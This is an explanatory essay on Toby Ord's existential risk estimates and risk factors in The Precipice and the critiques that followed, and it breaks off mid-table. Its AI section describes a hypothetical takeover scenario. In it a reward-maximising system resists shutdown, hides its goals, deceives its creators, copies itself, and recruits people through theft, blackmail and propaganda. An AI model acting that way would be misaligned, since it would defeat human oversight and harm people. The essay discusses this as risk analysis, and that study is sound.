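# Toby Ord on existential risk factors and AI, in The Precipice and after

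## What Ord meant by existential risk, and his estimates in 2020

Toby Ord is a moral philosopher at Oxford University. His early work dealt with global health and poverty, and he helped start effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. In *The Precipice* (2020), he turned to dangers that could destroy humanity's whole future. He argued that human power has grown much faster than human wisdom since the first atomic bomb. He called the resulting period of danger the "Precipice" and argued that it will end within a few centuries, either because people reduce the risk to a sustainable level or because a catastrophe occurs.

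Ord estimated the probability that each danger he discussed would cause an existential catastrophe. The figures make sense only if readers know how he defined that term, because he was not estimating the chance of wars or plagues, or even of billions of deaths.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. He built on the work of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk". Potential here means all the futures open to humanity, including those that depend on technology nobody has invented yet. In the second chapter of *The Precipice*, Ord also extends "humanity" to cover any moral agents that people may one day create.

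Extinction is the most obvious way to lose that potential. A second is a collapse of civilisation in which a disaster forces the survivors back to life before farming and damages the environment so badly that they can never rebuild. In the third, civilisation survives in a terrible condition that nobody can change. Ord's example, which he likens to George Orwell's *1984*, is a totalitarian world state whose surveillance and indoctrination make revolt impossible forever. Permanently losing control of the future to machines would also qualify, even if many people survived.

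In every case, the test is whether the loss is permanent. Derek Parfit, a philosopher Ord describes as his mentor, asked readers to compare two nuclear wars. The first kills 99% of the world's people, and after centuries of dark age the survivors' descendants fully rebuild civilisation. The second kills everyone. With a world population of seven billion, the second war kills about 70 million more people than the first, a small number compared with the billions who die in both. Only the second is an existential catastrophe, because humanity eventually recovers from the first.

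Ord thought recovery likely even after a worldwide collapse, by which he meant the loss of cities, writing and law everywhere. The Black Death killed between a fifth and a half of Europe's people and European civilisation survived, so he inferred that a collapse would take death rates above 50% in every part of the world. Separate groups have built civilisations from nothing at least seven times, and survivors of a modern disaster would start with domesticated crops and animals and could melt down old rails instead of smelting iron from ore. Ord accepted that a collapse would leave survivors more exposed to later disasters. A reader who doubts that they would rebuild should give higher figures than Ord did for any disaster that could kill most people but not everyone.

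He also considered a catastrophe to happen at the point of no return. In an interview, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), he explained that the catastrophe in an asteroid strike happens when the last chance to deflect the asteroid or stockpile food passes, which may be long before anyone dies. This matters most for climate change, where a century's emissions could determine an outcome that arrives much later.

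### Natural risks and the survival argument

Ord separated natural risks, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, from the risks that people create. The evidence for the two is very different. Humanity has survived natural risks for a long time, and from that record he could estimate an upper limit on the total risk from all natural causes, including those not yet discovered.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction is *p* in every century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 is (1 − *p*)<sup>2,000</sup>. With a *p* of 1%, that chance is about 2 in a billion. Humans have survived that long, so a natural risk of 1% per century is almost impossible to believe.

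Lower risks are harder to rule out. At 1 in 1,000 per century, the chance of lasting this long is about 14%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is about 82%. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the record supports a figure below 1 in 2,000. His final estimate of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs some further support, which the lifespans of other species offer. Mammal species typically last around a million years, or 10,000 centuries, which implies an average risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century.

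The argument depends on the assumption that natural risk has not been rising. Ord thought it had, if anything, fallen. People spent roughly the first 130,000 years of their history on a single continent, where one regional disaster might have killed them all. They now live across the globe and have many kinds of crops to eat if some fail.

A trickier objection is that only survivors can reason from their own survival. If disasters wiped out the people on nearly all of thousands of inhabited planets, the last few populations would look back on an unbroken record and wrongly conclude that they were safe. Ord's reply draws on a 2005 paper by Max Tegmark and Bostrom. If the risk were 50% per century, a species that evolved ten centuries sooner would have had about a thousand times the chance of surviving to observe the universe, so almost all observers would live near the earliest date at which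 observers could exist. Humans appeared 13.8 billion years into the history of the universe. If habitable planets formed well before the Earth did, this late arrival is strong evidence against a high background risk.

Some natural threats have also been measured directly, and these measurements show that a disaster can fall far short of Ord's definition. A supervolcanic eruption, which throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of rock, has about a 1 in 200 chance of happening in the next hundred years. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at about 1 in 10,000, because humanity has already survived such eruptions.

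### Human-caused risks

No comparable record exists for human-made dangers. Nuclear weapons were 75 years old when the book came out. Even if they had carried a risk of one in six per century, humanity would have had a nearly nine in ten chance of getting through those 75 years, so its survival is very weak evidence about the size of the risk. Ord therefore had to reason from how each disaster might unfold.

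Ord put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would escalate to nuclear war at between 10% and 50%, in line with what President Kennedy and one of his advisers thought at the time. But he warned against treating that as the chance of the end of humanity, which also depends on what the war would do. The main danger is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises above the rain clouds, blocks sunlight for years and shortens the growing season until harvests fail. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), recorded while he was writing the book, Ord said that researchers on nuclear winter speak of perhaps 90% of people dying, but do not generally predict that everyone would. He expected civilisation to continue in places like New Zealand. Most of the existential risk he saw in nuclear war and climate change came from effects that nobody has modelled. Scientists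 did not notice nuclear winter itself until more than thirty years after the first use of nuclear weapons.

Ord began the book thinking he could show fairly clearly that climate change posed little existential risk, but found that he could not quite do so.

Pandemics show why he rated newer technologies as so much more dangerous. A natural virus evolves to spread, and killing its host helps only if it helps the virus spread, but people who design a weapon may be trying to kill as many as possible. Ord therefore estimated the risk from engineered pandemics to be hundreds of times that from natural ones.

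### The estimates for the next hundred years

Each figure below is Ord's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from the listed cause within a century. The figures come from the table in the book's sixth chapter, most of which Wiblin read out in the 2020 interview. Aird (2020) also recorded them in a database of existential risk estimates by many people. "Unaligned AI" means an AI system more capable than humanity whose goals are not the ones people would want it to have.

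| Cause | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other human-caused risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
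| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |

Naturally arising pandemics have a separate row because the survival argument applies poorly to them, since modern travel has raised the danger and modern medicine has lowered it. The rows add up to 19%, or 18% if the risks are treated as independent. Both figures are close to 1 in 6, given how rough the estimates are. Unaligned AI makes up more than half of the total.

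Ord's probabilities express a reasonable degree of belief given the available evidence, since nobody can observe how often existential catastrophes happen. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the estimates were subjective, unlike the scientific figures elsewhere in *The Precipice*, and that a reader who followed all the evidence might still not feel compelled to accept them. He gave them anyway, writing in the book that he would "love to be pinned down", because phrases like "a grave risk" can mean anything from 1% to 99% and he wanted critics to have something definite to correct.

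Ord meant his estimates to show the right order of magnitude, and his caption to the table warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. Allowing for that error, the risk from unaligned AI is between about 3% and 30%, and the risk from engineered pandemics is between about 1% and 10%. These ranges overlap, so the ranking of AI above pandemics is uncertain. The risk from nuclear war, at most 0.3%, is well below both ranges.

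Other people who had thought hard about the subject gave estimates that differed by more than a factor of three. In Aird's database, the philosopher Will MacAskill, who worked with Ord to build effective altruism, puts existential risk this century at 1%. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median of 19% for human extinction before 2100, which is close to Ord's total although it covers only extinction. Aird cautions that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

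Ord's 1 in 6 also depends on an assumption about human behaviour. He expected people to take the dangers more seriously as the technologies matured and near misses accumulated, and he lowered his figures accordingly. Under business as usual, with the world mostly ignoring these risks, he put the total at about 1 in 3. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably remove before pulling the trigger. He admitted that "business as usual" is hard to define, which is partly why he led with the lower number. Someone who thinks the response has been weaker than Ord expected has reason to move towards 1 in 3, even if they agree with everything he wrote about the dangers.

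His views changed only a little while he wrote the book. In the 2018 conversation he had already settled on 1 in 6 overall and about 10% for AI, but he put the risk under business as usual at "one in two, or one in three" and gave biological risks about 5%. That left less than two percentage points of the total for everything else, and he wondered whether unknown risks deserved a larger share. In the published table, unforeseen and "other" human-caused risks total more than five points, while engineered pandemics fell to 1 in 30.

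Ord sorted the table by principal cause, so each row is a direct risk, meaning a threat that could itself cause an existential catastrophe. If two great powers went to war and one of them released an engineered virus that ended civilisation for good, the table would count the catastrophe under engineered pandemics. It has no row for the war that led to it. Ord told Andy Fitch, in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, that people who study existential risk tend to divide the dangers into silos in this way, and that while writing he came to see how much cuts across them. He used the term "existential risk factor" for a condition that raises the total chance of existential catastrophe. The table doesn't show how much of the 1 in 6 is due to such conditions, each of which worsens several dangers at once.

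## The risk factor and how Ord measured it, 2020 to 2022

Ord took the idea of a risk factor from his earlier work in global health. Researchers who study the global burden of disease add up the world's ill health and divide it among illnesses such as cancer and heart disease. A smoker who dies of a heart attack counts under heart disease, and smoking has no entry of its own. The researchers also ask how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked, or how many years of healthy life the world loses to alcohol. These questions span several illnesses, since smoking, for example, causes more than one.

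Ord's table of direct risks resembles a list of illnesses, and he also wanted to ask about risk factors, the equivalent of smoking. He defined a risk factor as anything that raises the total chance of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one itself. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) restated the definition to also cover anything that leaves people less able to respond to a catastrophe.

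An existential security factor lowers total existential risk. Ord's examples include peace between great powers and strong institutions for avoiding existential risk, and he thought education and prosperity might qualify too. To find risk factors, he suggested looking for things that put humanity, or its ability to make good decisions, under stress. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of working notes on the book, collects the passages where he names global economic stagnation, environmental collapse and a breakdown of the international order as risk factors. Even the threat of such things might be a risk factor if it caused enough panic or discord. He gave Fitch another example, mass unemployment caused by AI, which might push distressed countries towards radical new ideologies.

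### The measure, applied to great-power war

Let *R* be the total existential risk over the next hundred years as things stand, and *R*<sub>0</sub> the total if the factor were absent. The size of the factor is the difference:

*R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>

The difference is negative for a security factor, because total risk would be higher without it. The difference is measured in percentage points of existential risk, like the risks in Ord's table, so a factor can be compared directly with an asteroid or a pandemic.

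Ord's main example was great-power war. He asked Wiblin and colleagues to imagine a button that guaranteed a century without one, and guessed that pressing it would remove about a tenth of the total risk. That would lower the total by about 1.7 percentage points, from 1 in 6 (16.7%) to 15%.

That is roughly 170 times his estimate for all natural risks together. It is also about 17 times the direct risk from nuclear war, which he calculated by multiplying a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war by a 2% chance that it would end human potential. Only four risks in his table are larger, all of them human-caused. Ord used the comparison to challenge effective altruists' tendency to treat people working on asteroids as colleagues and people trying to ease tension between China and America as outsiders.

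Nuclear war can explain very little of the 1.7 points. Even if every nuclear war were between great powers, preventing them all would remove only 0.1 of a point. Nearly all the rest must come from great-power war worsening the larger human-caused dangers, including AI.

Ord expected this because he thought that, without the prospect of a great-power war, countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He pointed out to Fitch that one such war produced the atomic bomb and fear of another led to the nuclear build-up that followed. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that a war could push countries to use their weapons or fund the development of worse ones.

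The history of the Cold War supports the point about weapons. According to *Great power conflict*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the world had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and more than 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for years, and accidental releases from its laboratories killed dozens of people. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, so all of this came from the threat of war. More recently, a dispute about Taiwan disrupted cooperation on climate change when China pulled out of talks with the United States in 2022.

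### How firm is the figure of a tenth?

Ord did not derive the tenth from anything, and wrote in the book that it was impossible to be precise. He also wrote that the threat of great-power war drove most of the existential risk of the twentieth century. Someone who expected the next hundred years to resemble the last would choose a much larger fraction. The most likely reason for Ord's lower figure is that AI and engineered pandemics, which make up most of his total, could cause an existential catastrophe in peacetime.

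The wording of the question also affects the answer. In the interview Ord asked what would happen if a button prevented great-power war, which measures what people would gain by preventing it. In the book he asked how much of the risk would disappear if you *knew* that no such war was coming. Learning that the great powers will stay at peace for a century would also be evidence that their governments are competent and that diplomacy works, both of which would lower the risk from other dangers. The book's question could therefore give a larger number than the button question and overstate the gain from preventing war.

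The 1.7 points also depend on how likely war is. Ord recalled in 2024 that when he was writing, most people saw nuclear war as a forgotten menace. 80,000 Hours cites a later estimate of a 45% chance of a major great-power war by 2100. If that is right, and if only an actual war does any harm, Ord's figure implies that a war would raise the total risk by about 3.7 points, from 15% to just under 19%. The threat of war also does harm, so the war itself would have to add less than that.

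In 2022 the researcher Stephen Clare tried to estimate the existential risk from great power war by breaking it into parts. After reading the literature and speaking to about 20 experts, he put the chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, and the chance of one deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%. He then traced several routes from war to existential catastrophe and assigned a probability to each step. The routes included a nuclear winter, a victor who imposes its values on the world forever, and a second disaster that strikes while humanity is still weak.

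Almost all the risk in his model, more than 99%, came from weapons that nobody has invented yet. These were his inputs for that route:

| Step | If no great-power war happens | If one does |
|---|---|---|
| Someone develops transformative new weapons | More than 50% | More than 50% |
| Someone deploys them | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Their use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

Clare estimated an overall 1% to 2% chance that great-power war would lead to an existential disaster by 2100, which he noted was close to Ord's figure.

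I would be wary of that agreement.

 

Clare already knew Ord's figure, and Clare's own inputs allow a much wider range. Assuming a 50% chance that the weapons are developed and a 35% chance of war, the lowest values in the right-hand column give about 0.03% and the highest give about 3%. The inputs are unlikely to all sit at the same extreme, but a range of 1% to 2% is still narrow for numbers this uncertain. Clare expected some of them to change by a factor of ten with more research.

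The two estimates also differ in what they include. Clare thought that tension between great powers could make cooperation harder and speed up dangerous technology even without a war, but he left these effects out of his model because he was too unsure of their size. Ord's estimate of a tenth includes them, and lost cooperation was one of his two reasons for the figure. Several of the academics Clare consulted disliked the model, partly because it had no feedback loops, such as new weapons making countries more afraid of each other.

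80,000 Hours later put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused directly by war in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. Half of that is the risk of extinction, at 0.025% to 1%. The other half is a rough allowance for wars that people survive but that permanently change civilisation for the worse. The low figure for extinction is the sum of the risks from five kinds of warfare, at about 0.005% each. A statistical model that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to past wars gives a higher estimate. In the model, each war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone, or about 1.5% over 50 wars. 80,000 Hours considers this too high because the model extrapolates to a war more than 100 times the size of the Second World War.

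Ord's 1.7 points fall inside the 80,000 Hours range, but that range excludes the harm conflict does by undermining cooperation on other dangers. Someone could therefore accept the lowest figure in the range and still agree with Ord's estimate of a tenth.

### Climate change as both a risk and a factor

A danger listed in Ord's table can also be a risk factor. He put the direct risk from climate change at 0.1%, and gave Wiblin and colleagues a very rough guess of 0.1% to 1% for its effect as a factor. If the second figure covers only indirect effects, existential risk would be 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points lower without climate change.

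Ord was thinking mainly of the strain on governments. Countries have a limited willingness to cooperate for the common good, and climate change uses up a lot of it. It also occupies many dedicated people who could be working on other problems. When Koehler described this as distraction, Ord said the word was roughly right but made the effect sound too mild. He preferred to call climate change a stressor on national and international relations.

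He suggested that this stress might raise the largest risks by about a tenth. For his 10% estimate of the risk from AI alone, that is about 0.9 of a percentage point, close to the top of his range. He admitted that he was only sketching combinations of numbers. He also acknowledged that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk considered climate change a much bigger existential risk than he did, largely because of its indirect effects.

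### Why factors overlap, and the doubt about double catastrophes

The rows of Ord's table add up to roughly the total risk, but the contributions of risk factors don't have to. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a weapons laboratory releases a virus that ends civilisation, and that this can happen only if the great powers are in an arms race and international inspections have also collapsed. Ending the arms race would remove the whole 2%, and so would restoring inspections. Each factor therefore contributes two percentage points. Together they add up to four, twice the actual risk, because the same two points are counted under both factors.

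The opposite happens if an arms race and a collapse of inspections are both under way and either is enough to cause the release. Removing just one would then make no difference, so both would measure zero. For the same reason, nobody should add the 1.7 points for great-power war to the table's total, which already includes them across its rows.

A different kind of combination is the "double catastrophe", in which humanity survives one disaster but a second finishes it off. Many people worry about these, but Ord found it hard to make them likely enough to matter. If two independent disasters each have a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. Milder versions might each have a 1 in 10 chance, but the chance of both would still be only 1 in 100, and even then the pair might not be fatal.

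He tried the same reasoning on climate change and natural pandemics. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, and that it would multiply the existential risk from natural pandemics by ten. That risk starts at 1 in 10,000, so the expected increase is only about 0.005 of a percentage point. A factor matters most when it worsens a danger that is already large. Raising the much larger risk from engineered pandemics by just a tenth, for example, would add more than 0.3 of a point.

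This argument is weaker when one disaster makes the other more likely. If a war has a 1 in 100 chance of happening and would bring a 1 in 2 chance of a second disaster, the chance of both is 1 in 200, fifty times higher than if the two were independent. Ord accepted that such links could rescue the idea, and in the book he expected most pairs of risks to be positively correlated to some degree. But he doubted that the link between climate change and pandemics was strong enough, and said he would welcome attempts to prove him wrong. Clare reached a similar conclusion about war, putting the chance that a second disaster would destroy a weakened humanity at around 1 in 10,000, even if a great-power war took place.

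### When the direction of a factor is unclear

The obvious baseline for great-power war is a century without one, but economic growth has no such natural baseline. It also isn't clear whether growth raises or lowers existential risk. Ord listed global economic stagnation as a stressor, which implies that stagnation raises the risk. Michael Aird, who compiled the database of risk estimates, thought this more likely than not but far from certain. Growth might make a poor world safer by making it more stable, but endanger a rich one by bringing powerful weapons sooner.

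When someone asked Ord in 2020 whether faster growth would be good or bad, he said he didn't really know, and that the effect was small compared with that of work aimed directly at existential risk. The Precipice allows for variables that raise the risk over part of their range and lower it over the rest. Aird suggested that growth is one of these variables, and Ord's answer gives good reason to agree.

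Even international tension might have some benefits. Clare pointed out that rival countries may invest in defences, and that a divided world is less likely to make the same policy mistake everywhere at once. He was very uncertain whether tension raises or lowers existential risk on balance.

### Using risk factors to set priorities

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the concept was a "dangerous observation", because almost anything people already value, such as better education, might lower existential risk a little. He worried that people who cared about existential risk would use this as a reason to work on popular causes, where one more person makes little difference, and neglect specific dangers that hardly anyone works on. Koehler suggested that people would be tempted to conclude that whatever they already enjoyed doing was a security factor, and Ord agreed. But he thought the field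 would stay too insular without the concept.

Great-power war shows why the size of a risk factor alone is a poor guide to what to work on. 80,000 Hours very roughly estimates that 13,000 people in American government, think tanks and universities work on the most important aspects of great-power war, compared with an earlier estimate of about 400 working on existential risks from AI. Its best guess is that reducing the chance of conflict is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a catastrophe from biotechnology, by the same amount. On Ord's figures, great-power war contributes about half as much existential risk as engineered pandemics. If both estimates are right, most people would do more good by working on pandemics, unless they were unusually well suited to diplomacy.

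Four critics who spent seven weeks examining the book's sixth chapter praised the idea of risk factors and the mathematics of combining risks, but complained that Ord offers several ways to rank dangers and no rule for combining them. He asks how large a risk is, how easy it would be to reduce, how neglected it is, how soon it might arrive, how suddenly it would unfold and whether smaller disasters would give warning first. The critics imagined one person who puts AI first because it has the highest probability and may give no warning, and another who puts nuclear war first because it could happen sooner and is also a risk factor. They could not see how the two could settle their disagreement without each favouring the criteria that supported their own ranking.

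Ord's measure settles part of that argument. The second person has to say how many percentage points nuclear war adds as a risk factor, and can then compare that number with the figure for AI. The measure doesn't help decide how much extra weight an earlier danger deserves. The number would also still be a guess, and *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* stresses the difficulty of estimating the effect of something with little or no precedent.

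## Why the book counts unaligned AI as a direct risk, and the replies to 2024

Ord counted unaligned AI as a direct risk because he thought it could end humanity's potential on its own, whereas a great-power war could do so only through something else, such as a new weapon or a famine with no recovery. *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces the thirteen pages of *The Precipice* that make his case, and Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020) is a shorter excerpt from them.

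### The argument from loss of control

Ord begins by observing that people could now choose among a huge variety of futures if enough of them wanted to, while chimpanzees and blackbirds could not. He attributes this difference to human mental abilities, in which he includes communicating and working together across generations as well as intelligence in the narrow sense.

A system that surpassed people in almost every domain would take that advantage away. Ord thought this need not be a disaster, because people might keep control by building systems that always obey them or that share their goals. But nobody knew how to do either, and the few researchers who were trying were among the most worried.

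Ord explained the difficulty using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for some results and penalising it for others. Programmers can write the rule for rewards by hand, such as rewarding a program for points in an Atari game, or have the system infer the rule from a person's behaviour, such as by watching an expert fly a drone. Human values are too complicated to write down, and people disagree and change their minds, so he expected both methods to produce a flawed copy of those values. The flaw might do little harm in a weak system, but it does more harm in a more capable one, which can change more of the world.

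A system that maximises reward would also have reason to stop people from switching it off, because being switched off would reduce its reward. For the same reason, it would try to preserve its goals, gather resources and hide what it was doing until nobody could stop it. It would not need to fear or hate people to do any of this. Ord answered the quip that such a system must be clever enough to take over the world but too stupid to notice that people don't want it to. In his scenario, the system knows that its goals differ from theirs, which gives it a reason to deceive them.

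Ord thought films had misled people into expecting the threat to come from robots. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained power by persuading others to fight for them, and an AI system could do the same with words. In his scenario, the system first hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, which makes it almost impossible to delete. It then takes over millions of machines, steals money through them, and uses payment, blackmail and propaganda to recruit people. Human criminals have already done all of these things. In the final, more speculative step, the system might design new weapons, manipulate world leaders or have its followers use weapons of mass destruction on everyone else.

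Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was not claiming AI was an extinction risk. People might be the most interesting thing within an AI system's reach, he said, and it might keep them alive for its own purposes. They would still have permanently lost control of their future, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Ord allowed that the system might, by luck, leave people with a decent future. He also told Lucas Perry of the Future of Life Institute in 2020 that people might one day create digital beings to replace them. He would count these as "our rightful heirs" if they could fulfil humanity's potential. He feared losing the future to a system with the wrong goals, rather than to a worthy successor that people had chosen.

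### Where the 1 in 10 comes from

In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord split his estimate into two parts. He gave a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within a century, and a 20% chance that they then lose their potential:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Ord based the 50% on his own knowledge of the field and on surveys of experts and the public, which gave similar answers. A 2016 survey asked more than 300 machine learning researchers when AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, they gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. Some participants were asked about occupations instead of tasks, and their 50% date was 2138. Ord's figure of 50% by 2120 falls between the chances these answers imply for that year, which are more than 50% for tasks and slightly less than 50% for occupations.

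The 20% has weaker support. Ord based it mainly on the views of people working on alignment, who found the problem extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. Many of them presumably chose that work because they were already worried. According to Nautilus, half of the researchers in the 2016 survey put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-term outcome, such as extinction, at 5% or more. Replacing Ord's 20% with 5% would lower his estimate of the risk from AI to 2.5%.

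Ord's reply to someone who put the risk from AI at 2% was that this was not very different from 10%, because a modest amount of evidence could shift such an uncertain estimate by a factor of five. He also thought people should do much the same things in either case. He is right that a 2% chance of losing the future would justify a lot of work on AI safety. But the lower figure would cut his estimate of total existential risk from about 17% to about 9% and put engineered pandemics, at 3.3%, above AI.

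Ord objected to starting with an estimate near zero and demanding proof before raising it. He thought that, before looking at detailed evidence, a reasonable person could put the chance of people losing control to a more intelligent system anywhere between 5% and 95%. Multiplying that range by his 50% estimate gives a risk between 2.5% and 47.5%.

Koehler suggested that if the danger were obvious, people would refuse to build the system. Ord answered that countries had built nuclear weapons even though they knew how destructive a war would be. He added that the evidence about AI would probably remain unclear, so estimates of the risk would differ, and the people who thought it was small would be the ones to build the system.

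### Fodor's and Aird's criticisms

James Fodor published a much lower estimate in 2020. He divided the route to catastrophe into four steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

| Step | Fodor's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that outperforms people at essentially everything arrives within a century | 50% |
| It gains the power to dominate humanity | 10% |
| It has a reason to do so | 10% |
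| It causes extinction or keeps control permanently | 10% |

Multiplying these gives 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, 200 times lower than Ord's figure. Fodor doubted that AI researchers could predict progress in their field and thought deep learning had serious limits. He still gave the same 50% as Ord for the arrival of such AI, so they disagree only about what happens afterwards. Ord put the chance of losing control at 20%, while Fodor's last three steps together give 0.1%.

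On power, Fodor argued that human intelligence has barely changed in 10,000 years, and that human power has grown because people cooperate on a larger scale and build on earlier knowledge. Hitler and Stalin took over existing institutions, and Fodor doubted that a program without a body could inspire the same loyalty or fear. On motive, he objected that Ord assumes a system that maximises reward, whereas people often settle for what is good enough. He added that even if an AI system took control, its goals might change later.

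The point about motive is the strongest. Ord himself said he would be much less worried about a system that only answered questions, if nobody could or would turn it into an agent. The point about bodies is weaker, because people already persuade, hire and threaten each other online.

Fodor's last step is the hardest to defend. A system that had the power and a reason to take over would usually have a reason to stay in control, and a change in its goals would not necessarily lead it to give control back. One reader who replied to Fodor put this step at 99%, and put the total at about 1% if a single system had to overpower everyone, or about 8% if many systems could do it together. Together, the three separate estimates of 10% imply 99.9% confidence that people would keep or regain control, so they are less cautious than they may look individually. To reach Ord's 20%, each step would need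 a probability of about 58%.

Fodor also complained that Ord never explained how he reached his estimates. The two-part calculation partly answers this, but Ord did not break down the 20% further.

Ord had written that each of his risk estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird replied that even after years of research, someone might be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Ord's 10% estimate for AI could only be too high by that much, since ten times 10% is 100%. Ord's "easily" doesn't necessarily rule out larger errors, though, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that large, uncertain risks were the ones most likely to change with new evidence.

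Aird also asked which disasters the 10% covers. A system might pursue its own goals, make a catastrophic mistake while trying to follow instructions, or obey a malicious owner. It might also give people what they believe they value instead of what they would value after more thought. Ord concentrated on a system that seizes control. He mentioned deliberate misuse and a "slow slide into an AI-controlled future" as other threats, but didn't say whether the 10% included them. If it didn't, the total risk from AI would be higher than 10%.

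There is a partial answer in Ord's interview, where he described the 20% as the chance that people do not stay in charge of their future. That seems to include a gradual loss of control. It is less clear whether it includes a dictator with obedient AI, since at least one person would still be in charge.

### AI as a risk factor

Aird's list also includes AI making nuclear strategy less stable, in which case nuclear weapons would do the damage. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen looked for more effects of this kind. They applied Ord's definition of a risk factor to AI that already existed or was clearly coming. They also accepted that some of the risks from more powerful systems were real.

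Many of their pathways involve rivalry between countries. A race to develop AI could use up attention and money needed to address other dangers, and make a nuclear first strike or a biological weapons programme more likely. AI may also help cyberattackers more than defenders, which would make rival governments more suspicious of each other. Countries or companies in a race might also cut corners on safety, which raises the risk from unaligned AI itself.

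Other pathways affect how well societies respond to danger. Social media companies use AI to keep people's attention, which can spread false claims and deepen political divisions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen pointed to misinformation about COVID-19 and argued that the same problem could weaken the response to a worse pandemic or to climate change. Large technology companies can also resist regulation, as when Facebook restricted Australian news outlets in 2021 during a dispute over a law that would make platforms pay for news.

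AI could also do more direct damage by helping someone design a dangerous virus. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen included the emissions from training AI as well, citing an estimate of 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one language model. That is a tiny share of world emissions, which are tens of billions of tonnes a year.

AI surveillance is different because it could help a repressive government stay in power forever. That would itself be an existential catastrophe, and Ord includes dystopias in his 1 in 50 estimate for "other" human-caused risks.

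Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen thought rivalry between countries deserved particular attention because it affects five of the six sources of risk they considered. They gave no probabilities and warned that counting such connections was only a rough guide. Unaligned AI is the largest of those risks by Ord's estimates, which suggests looking first at how rivalry affects it.

### Catastrophes that build up slowly

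Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasted a "decisive" catastrophe, caused suddenly by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Fake content has destroyed trust in public information, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Poorly secured household devices let attackers into larger networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that can no longer cooperate drift into wars, with each failure making the next one worse.

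Kasirzadeh treated Ord as a supporter of the decisive view, quoting his description of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". But in the same passage Ord called it "the point where we failed", and people could reach that point slowly. He thought of climate change this way, and his scenario of a slow slide towards AI control does not need a sudden takeover either.

Her scenario can fit both of Ord's categories. The loss of trust and the unemployment are risk factors, because they make society less able to survive a shock. If the combined effects of AI then cause a permanent collapse, the whole sequence is a direct risk. If a nuclear war is the final cause, Ord's table would list the catastrophe under nuclear war, with AI as a risk factor.

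The argument is weakest on whether the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh replied that the modern world is far more interconnected than past civilisations, and cited COVID-19 as an example of how quickly a crisis can spread. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not why survivors could never rebuild. Ord thought recovery was likely even after a worldwide collapse, so he would probably consider this scenario much less likely than a permanent AI takeover.

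### AI as protection against other risks

Ord wrote that AI might help people solve other existential risks or notice ones they had missed. He saw his argument as a reason for caution, not for giving up on AI. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) considered what this implies about when superintelligence should arrive. Delay gives researchers more time to make it safe, but leaves people to face other dangers without its help.

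McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would carry a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. He used Ord's figures to estimate that natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers add only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year. Delaying superintelligence is clearly better if those are the only other risks.

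Risks from other new technologies make it harder to decide whether to hurry AI development. McAleese added up Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for other and unforeseen human-caused risks, and got about 8%, close to the 10% for AI. He concluded that hurrying might be safer if these risks were larger than AI risk or growing. But 8% spread evenly over a century is 0.08 percentage points a year. On his own numbers, hurrying makes sense only if those risks are concentrated in a short period or safety research slows greatly.

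These claims are all compatible with Ord's, because his categories apply to the ways a catastrophe could happen and not to whole technologies:

| What happens | How Ord's scheme treats it |
|---|---|
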